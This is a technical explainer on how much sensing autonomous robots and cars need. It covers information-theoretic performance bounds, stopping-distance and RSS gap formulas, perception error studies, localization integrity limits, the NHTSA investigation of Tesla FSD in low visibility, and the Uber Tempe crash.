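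The lava problem, a standard test case, shows how much a robot can sometimes do without sensing. The robot is in one of five places in a row: two ordinary places, the goal, another ordinary place and lava. It starts anywhere except in the lava and moves left or right. Over five steps, it scores 1 for each step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. The moves left, right, right bring it to the goal from every starting point, with an average total of 3.425. A robot that always knew where it was would average 4.1, so a perfect sensor adds only 0.675. For a sensor that gives no information, the method gives an upper limit of 3.5, close to the average achieved without sensing. Calculating this limit took about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to solve the problem exactly.

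A robot trying to catch a falling ball has no good strategy without sensing, because the ball is as likely to drift left as right. The robot moves along the ground at up to 0.4 metres per second and scores nothing at any step when it is half a metre or more from being under the ball. Majumdar and colleagues gave one controller perfect readings, and it scored higher than any controller could with a sensor whose error in horizontal position had a standard deviation of half a metre.

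The obstacle test is the closest to driving. A simulated robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and chooses one of ten manoeuvres, using a depth sensor that measures distance along a number of rays. The average score is the probability of getting through without a collision. With 5 rays, the ceiling for any possible program was 0.79, at 95% confidence, while a neural network with a 50-ray sensor scored about 0.86. Any program using the 5-ray sensor would therefore collide in at least 21% of runs, so a team could reject that sensor for this task without writing a program for it. Similarly, a network whose sensor had a random error of 0.1 metres beat the ceiling for an error of 0.4 metres.

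### An obstacle on the left or the right

Two small cases show when the ceiling is useful. A robot has to pass an obstacle that blocks either the left or right side of its path. It scores 1 for getting past and 0 for a collision. Its sensor correctly reports which side is blocked 90% of the time.

| | Obstacle equally likely on either side | Obstacle on the left 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score without the sensor | 0.5 | 0.99 |
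| Information from one reading | 0.53 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Best average score with the sensor | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Ceiling from mutual information | 0.9 | 1 |

When both sides are equally likely, the robot can only guess without a sensor. The sensor supplies 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *x*. By the inequality, the highest possible probability of a correct choice is then exactly 0.9. The robot reaches this limit by always following the sensor, so no program can do better.

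In the other case the robot should always pass on the right, even when the sensor reports an obstacle there. Such a report is correct in 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 of all runs and false in 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. It therefore raises the probability of an obstacle on the right from 1% to only 8.3%, and the right side is still the better choice. The sensor would have to be accurate more than 99% of the time to change the robot's action.

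The ceiling does not reflect this. It allows a perfect score once the sensor supplies log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, and this sensor supplies 0.025. The formula measures how much information there is, but not whether it is enough to change an action. Majumdar and colleagues also allow measures of information other than Kullback–Leibler divergence. One of these, total variation, gave their tightest results in the lava problem when the sensor was inaccurate. Here it lowers the ceiling to 0.998, which would mean at least 2 collisions in 1,000 runs, while the true minimum is 10.

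The gap becomes more serious as the hazard becomes rarer. If the obstacle is on the right once in a million runs, the sensor supplies about 2.5 millionths of a bit, and 1.4 millionths are enough for a ceiling of 1. But the robot would have reason to act on the sensor only if the sensor were right more than 999,999 times in a million. Most hazards in a safety case are rare, so developers would most like help from the bound in cases like this.

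The robot that always passes on the right has an average score of 0.99 because obstacles on the right are rare, but it hits every one of them and none of those on the left. A developer can detect this by measuring the two kinds of error separately, as in the crossing table. If a sensor is correct 90% of the time, the percentage of right-hand obstacles the robot hits and the percentage of left-hand obstacles it hits must add up to at least 20%, whatever the program and however rare the hazard.

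The same sensor, though useless for choosing a side on this street, becomes valuable if the robot can also stop in front of the obstacle for a guaranteed score of 0.95. The robot should then stop whenever the sensor reports an obstacle on the right, because passing there would score only 0.917 on average. This reduces collisions from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 1,000 and raises the average score from 0.99 to 0.9936, although the robot now stops in about 11% of runs.

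No fixed number of bits separates safe decisions from unsafe ones. A minimum exists only once the developers have specified what the robot has to achieve, which actions it can take, and how bad each outcome is. A robot that is allowed to stand still forever needs no information to avoid driving into things. A car on a road cannot avoid the problem by always stopping, because stopping can cause a crash.

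### Tighter bounds since 2022

Researchers have been able to remove one cause of the looseness. In a task with many steps, the original method calculates the sensor's information as if its readings were not used for control. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, point out that this overstates the information the sensor provides, especially when feedback is working well.

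In lane keeping, for example, suppose that a car's position has a standard deviation of 2 metres when the car ignores its sensor, and that the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If both are normally distributed, one reading gives ½ log₂(1 + 2²/0.1²), or about 4.3 bits. If the car steers well, its position might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres, and the same reading then gives half a bit. The original method assigns the sensor the larger value.

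Pacelli and Theodorou work with costs, so they derive a lower bound instead of an upper one. They start with a possible value for the lowest achievable cost. A controller that achieves it must keep the system close to its target, which limits how much information the sensor can provide, and therefore how far the controller can reduce the cost. Only one starting value matches the limit it implies, and they prove that the optimal cost cannot be lower. In a simple linear problem with a known solution, their bound was more than 80% of the optimal cost at moderate sensor noise. In a simulation of a car following a target, it gave useful limits at every noise level, while a bound based on the uncontrolled car gave none.

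The new method also covers continuous actions and unbounded costs, and it includes the earlier bound as a special case. It doesn't improve the result for the example in which the obstacle is on the left 99% of the time. A single decision has no earlier steering to take into account, and with only two possible scores the calculation is the same as before and still gives a minimum cost of zero.

*Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) divides a robot's possible beliefs into a finite number of cells and bounds how much reward the robot loses by remembering only which cell its belief is in. Finer cells reduce this loss but not the loss from sensor noise, which sets a minimum loss even for a decision rule with unlimited capacity. A team whose robot performs badly would want to know which loss is responsible, since more memory and computing power can reduce the first, but only better measurements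 or a different task can reduce the second.

### What the bounds require and leave out

All these calculations start from a model of the sensor and a probability for each state of the world. In the bound of Majumdar and colleagues, the model has to give the probability of any reading in any state, and they leave inaccurate models to future work. Underestimating how informative the sensor is matters more than overestimating it, because the calculation may then rule out a sensor that would have been good enough. If the model overestimates the sensor, for example because rain makes the real readings less informative, the ceiling is still valid but higher than it should be.

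The assumed probabilities matter as much. Suppose the developers believe that the obstacle is on the left 99% of the time, but the true figure on the streets where the robot works is 80%. They would conclude that the sensor is useless and have the robot always pass on the right, scoring 0.8. The robot would have scored 0.9 by following the sensor, but the developers cannot correct their mistake by studying the sensor more closely, because the error is in their estimate of how often the obstacle is on the left.

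The original method also scales poorly because it goes through every possible sequence of actions. In the ball-catching problem, the robot has nine speeds and five steps, which makes 59,049 sequences. Twenty steps would make about 10¹⁹. A car driving through a town makes far more decisions, with a continuous range of steering and braking, so nobody can yet run the calculation for a whole journey to compare cameras with lidar.

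Even where the calculation is possible, it can only rule designs out. If the ceiling is 0.79, the sensor cannot support 90% safe passage, and developers can replace it, slow the robot down or give it an easier task. A robot with a ceiling of 0.999 may still be unsafe, because the best possible program may fall well short of that ceiling, as it does with the obstacle on the left, and the program the developers write may perform worse than the best possible one.

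## How good must the sensor data be?

Engineers who choose sensors for a car start from the distance the car needs for the manoeuvre that keeps it safe. This distance is a simpler quantity than the information bound. At the crossing, and for most road hazards, the manoeuvre is stopping.

### How far ahead must the car see?

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when an object comes within range of its sensors. During the reaction time *t*, the software processes the readings, confirms the object and applies the brakes, and the car covers a distance *vt*. If it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The sensors must therefore detect a stationary object from a distance of at least

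*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The table uses an assumed reaction time of half a second. The higher braking rate corresponds to firm braking on a dry road, and the lower one to what a slippery road might allow.

| Speed | Range needed at 6 m/s² | Range needed at 3 m/s² | Added by a further 0.1 s of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 39 m | 1.4 m |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 171 m | 3.1 m |

The extra delay in the last column matters more than it appears to, because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows. A car that detects an object at exactly the required distance but reacts 0.1 seconds late hits it at a speed of √(2*ax*), where *a* is the deceleration and *x* is the extra distance the car needed to stop. At 6 m/s², that is about 15 km/h for a car that was travelling at 50 km/h and 22 km/h for one travelling at 110 km/h.

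A wrong assumption about grip has far worse consequences. If the developers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s² but the road allows only 3 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a person 23 metres ahead will hit that person at about 35 km/h.

If the car can see no further than *d*, rearranging the formula gives its highest safe speed as −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*). If the parked van hides people until the car is 10 metres away from them, the car must be travelling at no more than about 30 km/h on a dry road, or about 23 km/h on a slippery one. In fog that limits the view to 60 metres, the highest safe speed on a slippery road is about 63 km/h.

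### Following another vehicle

A vehicle in front also needs room to stop, so a following car can safely be closer to it than to a stationary object. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, worked out how much closer in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper's rules, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), set a minimum gap of

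*d* = *vρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*v* + *αρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* is the speed of the vehicle in front. The following car's response time is *ρ*, and *α* is the most it could accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the vehicle in front brakes at a rate of at most *B*.

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it responds, assuming pessimistically that it is accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle in front. If the vehicle in front is stationary and the following car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the range calculation.

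If both vehicles are travelling at 110 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *α* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 40 metres. The braking rates are assumptions of the kind Hawkins and colleagues want developers to validate. The gap is too short if the vehicle in front hits a wall, because it then stops faster than brakes could stop it.

The car needs exact speeds for the formula and an exact gap to compare with the result, but it has only measurements. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to *δ* and the measured speed of the vehicle in front by up to *ε*, the car has to subtract *δ* from the gap and use *u* − *ε* instead of *u* in the formula. In the example, a possible error of 1 metre in the gap adds 1 metre to the measured gap the car needs. A possible error of 1 metre per second adds 3.8 metres if it is in the speed of the vehicle in front and 5.8 metres if it is in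 the car's own speed. A requirement that sets a tight limit on distance errors and a loose one on speed errors therefore fails to address the larger problem.

Radar measures relative speed directly, from the change in frequency of its echo. A sensor that measures only distance must calculate speed from successive readings. If two readings half a second apart each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the calculated speed has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres per second. More readings reduce the error, but the time taken to collect them adds to *ρ*.

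### Direction, accuracy and the two kinds of error

The sensors must also cover the right directions. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react, a car needs 2.8 seconds to stop on a dry road and 5.1 seconds on a slippery one. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.9 metres in 2.8 seconds and 7.2 metres in 5.1 seconds, so the sensors have to cover a good part of the pavement as well as the road. A car pulling out of a side street needs sensors that cover its sides. If it takes four seconds to clear the junction, it has to detect traffic approaching at 50 km/h from about 56 metres away.

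Accuracy requirements depend on distance too. A 1.5-degree error in direction shifts an object's measured position sideways by about a metre at 39 metres, which could put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. At 171 metres the shift is 4.5 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, so the car may be unable to determine whether a stationary lorry is in its own lane or the next one.

The requirement also needs separate limits for missed objects and phantoms. The danger from a phantom depends on how hard the car brakes and what is behind it. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ended the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. This is some evidence that needless slowing is often less dangerous than a hazard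 analysis that lists rear-end collisions would suggest. The decision does not establish an acceptable rate of phantoms, because cars can also brake unexpectedly for other reasons.

Developers often add a second kind of sensor to reduce misses. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But suppose that for one person in 1,000 the conditions are so bad that each sensor has an even chance of missing, and that otherwise each misses one in 2,000. Each sensor still misses about one person in 1,000 overall, yet both miss the same person about once in 4,000, or 250 times as often as if their misses were independent. Developers can detect this only by recording both sensors on the same scenes, especially in conditions likely to impair both.

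A car that reacts whenever either sensor reports a person also reacts to the false detections of both. If it reacts only when the two agree, it avoids most false detections but fails to react to anyone that either sensor misses. The requirement for independence therefore needs an accompanying rule for what the car does when its sensors disagree.

### How many frames a second?

A driverless car may have a dozen cameras, and its computer may not be able to process every image. In *Zhuyi*, Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) calculated how many frames per second the car must process from each camera in a given situation. They noted that RSS provides rules for planning but little guidance on designing the perception system.

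The method works like the range calculation but solves for the delay. For each nearby vehicle or other moving object, the program tests processing delays from one second downwards and takes the longest that still lets the car avoid a collision by braking hard. The distance the car covers while reacting and braking must be no more than 90% of the available gap, and the car's final speed no more than 90% of the other vehicle's. The reaction time includes time to confirm an object over several frames (five in the tests). A camera's required frame rate is one divided by the shortest delay found for any object in its view.

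Hsiao and colleagues tested this in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road, using driving software from the chip maker NVIDIA. In one, the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle, and the car can only brake because there is traffic on both sides. The car avoided a collision with as few as 2 frames a second at 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), but needed 6 at twice that speed. In five of the other scenarios, less than one frame a second was enough. The calculated rates were above the minimum in every scenario. They peaked at a total of 32 frames a second across the three cameras studied, or 36% of the 90 the cameras would supply at 30 each.

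A higher frame rate helps only if the vehicle has enough distance left to avoid the collision. For an obstacle 100 metres away, 5 frames a second was enough even at motorway speeds. At 30 metres and above 25 miles per hour, the required rate could be much higher, and for many combinations of speeds no frame rate would have prevented the collision.

The calculation covers only objects the car has already detected. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects, and errors in perception, to future work. This omission is serious at the parked van. With nobody in view, the calculation could allow the camera facing the pavement to run at 2 frames a second. If someone then steps out and the software needs five frames to confirm a person, confirmation takes two and a half seconds, during which a car doing 50 km/h travels 35 metres. A developer using such a method would need to set a minimum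 frame rate for any camera facing a place where someone could appear.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers of detectors commonly report how often the software finds an object and how well the box it draws overlaps the true one. One benchmark counts a car as correctly detected if the overlap is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover, and a pedestrian if it is at least 50%. Like recall, an average of these results over thousands of images doesn't show which misses matter or how they are spread over time.

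Two detectors that process 10 frames a second can both find a pedestrian in 90% of frames but miss the person for different lengths of time. One misses every tenth frame, so each gap lasts only a moment. The other works perfectly for 18 seconds and then fails for 2. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in those 2 seconds, further than it needs to stop on a dry road.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how perception errors affect driving. They connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program, to a simulator and replaced Apollo's perception with a perception error model, which adds errors to the true positions of all objects before passing them on. The errors can depend on time, on where an object is relative to the car, and on conditions such as fog or darkness. Developers can then test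 the decision software against many kinds of bad data without simulating each camera image.

In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. The model switched at random between detecting the vehicle and losing it, and the researchers varied the share of time spent in each state and how long each period lasted. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

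The requirement should limit how often long gaps occur, because a limit on the average gap would still allow some long ones. If each missed frame has a probability *q* of being the last in its gap, a gap averages 1/*q* frames and lasts longer than *n* frames with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 10 frames a second, *q* = 0.2 gives an average gap of half a second, but about one gap in 87 lasts longer than 2 seconds.

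Tests with a pedestrian crossing the road gave a different result. Errors with standard deviations of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction hardly affected safety. Piazzoni and colleagues then gave Apollo perfect detections in every frame but made it sometimes lose track of the pedestrian between frames and treat the same person as a new object. When this happened in about half of the frames, Apollo could not work out how fast the person was moving, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. This perception system would have scored perfectly on a measure of accuracy in single images. Piazzoni and colleagues compare the failure to the 2018 Uber crash.

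Apollo failed even with perfect data when the pedestrian was standing in the middle of the road. The 75% threshold is not suitable as a requirement because it comes from simulations of one early program, with errors the researchers designed by hand. The same error can be harmless in one manoeuvre and fatal in another, and this finding does apply more widely. Briefly losing track of a vehicle straight ahead did little harm, but repeatedly losing track of someone crossing the road did cause harm.

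### Measuring the effect on the plan

Instead of guessing which errors matter, developers can measure how much each one changes what the car intends to do. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a way to do this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a neural network on recordings of human driving to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. The network makes one prediction from the true objects and another from the detected ones. Their metric adds up the difference between the two over the next few seconds:

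Σₜ *D*(*p*(*x*ₜ | true objects) ‖ *p*(*x*ₜ | detected objects)),

where *x*ₜ is the car's position at time *t*, *p* is the probability that the network gives to each position, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the information bound.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the planner has only two choices and gives stopping a probability of 95% when it receives the true objects. If the detector misses a person at the crossing and this probability falls to 10%, the divergence is about 2.9 bits. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the probability falls only to 94%, the divergence is about 0.001 bits. A conventional score could count both errors equally, as one missed object each.

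The metric does not distinguish dangerous changes from inconvenient ones. If the planner gives carrying on a probability of 95% with the true objects and 10% with a phantom added, the divergence is again 2.9 bits, although the car only stops unnecessarily. The result also depends on the planner. If the planner ignored people standing in the road, as Apollo apparently did, failing to detect them would not affect the result. Developers can use the metric to find errors that deserve attention, but they still need the hazard analysis to decide how bad each one is.

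### Data that carry a bound on their own error

A position reading with an error of 20 centimetres may be good enough to keep a car in its lane, but the car can't measure that error directly, so it needs an estimate of how large the error might be at that moment. Engineers say data has integrity if it comes with a bound on its error, or if a warning arrives in time when the bound no longer holds. *System elements required to guarantee the reliability, availability and integrity*, a study of airborne autonomous systems, treats very high integrity of information as one way to make safety-critical decisions robust.

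Satellite navigation for aircraft has the most developed version of this idea. The receiver calculates a protection level, a distance set so that there is only a very small, specified probability that the true position error will exceed it without warning. It calculates this distance from the geometry of the satellites in view and conservative models of the errors in their signals. The crew may not use the system for a manoeuvre if the protection level is above the alert limit, which is the largest position error allowed for that manoeuvre.

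The vertical alert limit is 35 metres for satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the runway. The approach can continue with a protection level of 20 metres but not with one of 40 metres, even if the actual error is only 1 metre, because nobody on board can know the actual error. The dangerous case is an actual error of 50 metres with a protection level of 20 metres, because the receiver then reports that the position is good enough when it is not.

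Cars need much smaller limits. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues derived limits for American roads from the width and curvature of lanes and the size of vehicles. They allowed about one failure in 100 million hours of operation.

| Road and direction | Alert limit | Error not to be exceeded 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, sideways | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
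| Motorway, along the road | 1.40 m | 0.48 m |
| Local street, both directions | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |

The two columns are related by the normal distribution, in which an error exceeds 1.96 standard deviations 5% of the time and 5.73 standard deviations once in 100 million. For errors to exceed the alert limit of 0.57 metres only once in 100 million, the standard deviation must be about 0.10 metres. The error at the 95% level is then 0.20 metres, about a third of the alert limit.

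Large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts, for instance when satellite signals reflect off buildings. A receiver could then meet the 95% requirement comfortably and still exceed the alert limit far too often. Cars also need faster warnings than aircraft. The approach system has about six seconds to warn the crew, and a car on a motorway travels more than 180 metres in that time.

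Object detection has no equally mature protection level. A detector's confidence score of 0.98 can serve as a bound only if developers have shown that it matches how often the detector is right in the conditions where the car is driving. At the crossing or in fog, the car could use a statement such as "no person within 40 metres, with nothing established beyond that". It could then put the 40 metres into the range formula to choose its speed.

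### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla's camera-only position in its dispute with Waymo dates from 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing at the time that the cameras had become so good that radar was reducing the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that since people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks make sense as the general solution.

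A second sensor, even a noisy one, never reduces the information available, because an ideal program could ignore it whenever it was unhelpful. A real program may fail to do so. Radar, for example, has much coarser resolution than a camera and can register a metal sign or bridge as an obstacle on the road. Software that relies on it too heavily will brake when nothing is in the way, so a developer may reasonably prefer one good source to two that the software combines badly.

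Human drivers show that vision can be enough for driving, at least with a human brain to interpret it, but this does not show that Tesla's cameras and software are equal to human eyes and brains. People also crash in fog. A careful driver who can see only 60 metres slows down, so the comparison with human drivers supports a camera-only car only if the car also slows down.

Jalopnik argues the opposite, that the conditions that blind cameras have little effect on radar and lidar. The argument is good for radar, whose long waves pass through fog and dust, but weaker for lidar, because droplets and dust also scatter laser light. Radar also measures speed directly, which helps the RSS calculation, and it fails for different reasons than a camera does.

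For a given road and speed, each design must reliably detect a vehicle or person from far enough away to stop, even in fog, smoke or glare. If a camera-only car can detect a stationary vehicle from 93 metres in low sun, it can drive at 110 km/h in that light on a dry road. Otherwise it must slow down or use another sensor. Its detection range could differ with the weather.

### The American investigation of Tesla

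Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is not fully autonomous, because a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Its record is still relevant because the car must recognise when its camera images are no longer good enough. When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it introduced software to detect this and alert the driver. The software has the same purpose as the warning in a satellite-navigation system.

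NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. When it completed the preliminary stage in March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

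An alert is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. Suppose a driver needs 2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 110 km/h the car covers 61 metres in that time and another 78 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The alert would have to come about 139 metres before a stationary vehicle, whereas an automated car that starts braking within half a second would need 93 metres.

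Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began work on an update to the detection software the next day, in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also said it had developed a way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. The agency believed that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

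NHTSA then moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of the investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It added six more recent incidents for study and extended its concern to the updated software. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the choice of cameras itself. The agency's documents do not compare Tesla's crash rate with that of cars that have radar, and nine crashes cannot show which design is safer without the distance driven in similar conditions.

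The questions NHTSA has since asked Tesla come close to a list of sensor requirements. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. Tesla must give the numbers of correct, missed and false results for its detection software and describe any increase in misses caused by reducing needless braking. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Finally, it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

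The letter lists public claims for Tesla to justify, including Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed on 6 August, at Tesla's request, to allow more time for some of them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in California on 13 October, described the investigation as ongoing.

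In November 2026 Tesla began to release a new version of the software. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the company claims the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and has improved how the car chooses its speed in bad weather. The first claim is hard to assess without a definition of a safety-critical case. The change to speed could matter more for visibility, because a car that slows as its view shortens can satisfy the range calculation without radar, provided it knows how far it can see.

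## What must the system's model of the world contain?

A car can slow down for fog only if its software tracks how far its sensors can detect objects. That distance is part of the car's world model, together with the position of a parked van, the speed of a car behind and everything else that affects its decisions. The model can be wrong even when every sensor works perfectly.

### Two meanings of "world model"

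In safety engineering, a world model is usually a continuously updated estimate of which objects are nearby, which space is free, and where things will probably move in the next few seconds. In machine learning, it is usually a neural network that has learned from recordings how scenes develop and can generate new scenes, including ones that never happened.

Software builds the running estimate by repeating a short cycle, often ten or more times a second. It predicts where each known object should be by now, matches new measurements to those predictions, and corrects each object's position. Suppose it predicts that a pedestrian is 2.86 metres from the car's path, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres puts the person at 2.90 metres. A standard method, the Kalman filter, moves the estimate towards the measurement by the fraction

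*K* = 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2,

which gives 2.868 metres. The new standard deviation is about 0.09 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The software also needs each object's earlier positions, because it uses them to estimate speed and direction.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a generative network developed at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The researchers started with Stable Video Diffusion, an existing network that generates short videos. They compressed real driving clips of 25 frames, added random noise, and trained the network to recover the clean versions. The network also received a camera image, the path the car took, and sometimes boxes marking where other road users went. Given a current image and a planned path, the trained network can generate a video of what might follow. Without the boxes, it must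 also generate the other road users' movements.

A car can use such a network to compare plans. The Wisconsin researchers generate a video for each candidate path and score it as

*R* = *S* × (weighted average of time margin, progress and comfort),

where every quantity lies between 0 and 1. The safety factor *S* falls if the video contains a collision, and falls further if the collision comes early. The car takes the path with the highest score.

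Other developers use generative networks to produce scenes for training and testing. GAIA-2, from 2025, generates matching views for several cameras. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer use, the world-action model, in which developers train a video-generating network to produce driving plans as well. They hope a network that has learned how scenes change will also drive well.

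### The collision in Tempe

In the 2018 Uber crash, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The report includes the car's record of how its software classified her. The label kept changing, although Pinto and colleagues mention only an "unknown object".

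| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
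| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and on its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new, so it lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was.

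A correct label would not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a marked crossing, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

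The positions alone contained most of the information the car needed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in the three seconds between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a tracker that kept the positions could have shown that something was crossing the road, even without identifying it. The car also had enough room to stop. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, travelling at 72 km/h. With half a second to react and firm braking at 6 m/s², it needed about 43 metres.

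Uber's staff knew that people crossed roads in such places, but the software made little use of this knowledge. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from marked crossings, and their training covered jaywalkers.

Failures outside the world model also contributed to the crash. The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone instead of supervising the car. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and the way the software handled emergencies. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. But the car had already lost 4.4 seconds before it detected the danger, mostly because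 of its world model.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. The company reported that in a simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes corrected this failure, but only weak evidence about other failures, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a case its engineers had already studied.

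### What the model has to represent

A car's model must include several things besides the history of each object. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, propose that a model should prioritize information that could change which action is acceptable. Their examples include hidden areas, right of way, room to escape, and uncertainty about how others will respond. The table applies these to the pedestrian crossing and adds object history and the car's own condition.

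| What the model represents | Example at the crossing | Why the decision depends on it | What may be uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their history | Someone has been walking towards the kerb for three seconds | Past movement reveals speed and direction even if the class is unclear | Position, speed and class |
| Hidden areas | Pavement behind the van | Someone may step out | Whether anyone is there |
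| Right of way | A person on the crossing has priority | It settles who should wait | Whether people will follow the rule |
| Others' possible responses | A person may stop, hurry or turn back as the car slows | The car's action changes what others do | Which response will follow |
| Escape space | Room to stop, or a clear lane beside the car | An evasive plan needs somewhere to go | Grip, and whether the gap will stay open |
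| The system's own condition | A dirty rear camera or weak brakes | The car may be unable to carry out a manoeuvre safely | Faults that the car has not detected |

The model should record the uncertainty of each item, because a single label can hide how close the alternatives are. If the probability of "bicycle" rises from 49% to 51% while that of "vehicle" falls from 51% to 49%, the most likely label changes even though the evidence has hardly changed. Software that keeps both probabilities, and tracks position separately from class, loses no information when the label changes.

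The system must also keep right-of-way rules separate from its predictions of what other road users will do. The rules help the car choose its own behaviour, but a car that uses them to predict everyone else's will be wrong about anyone who breaks them. In Tempe, for example, the pedestrian was crossing where Arizona law did not allow it.

Room to swerve can disappear quickly. In Tempe, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Ma and colleagues describe two scenes that look alike and have similar short-term movements, but in one, a guardrail and a neighbouring vehicle leave no room to swerve. A measure of how accurately the model predicts positions would hardly distinguish them, although a driver would want to keep a longer gap in the scene with the guardrail.

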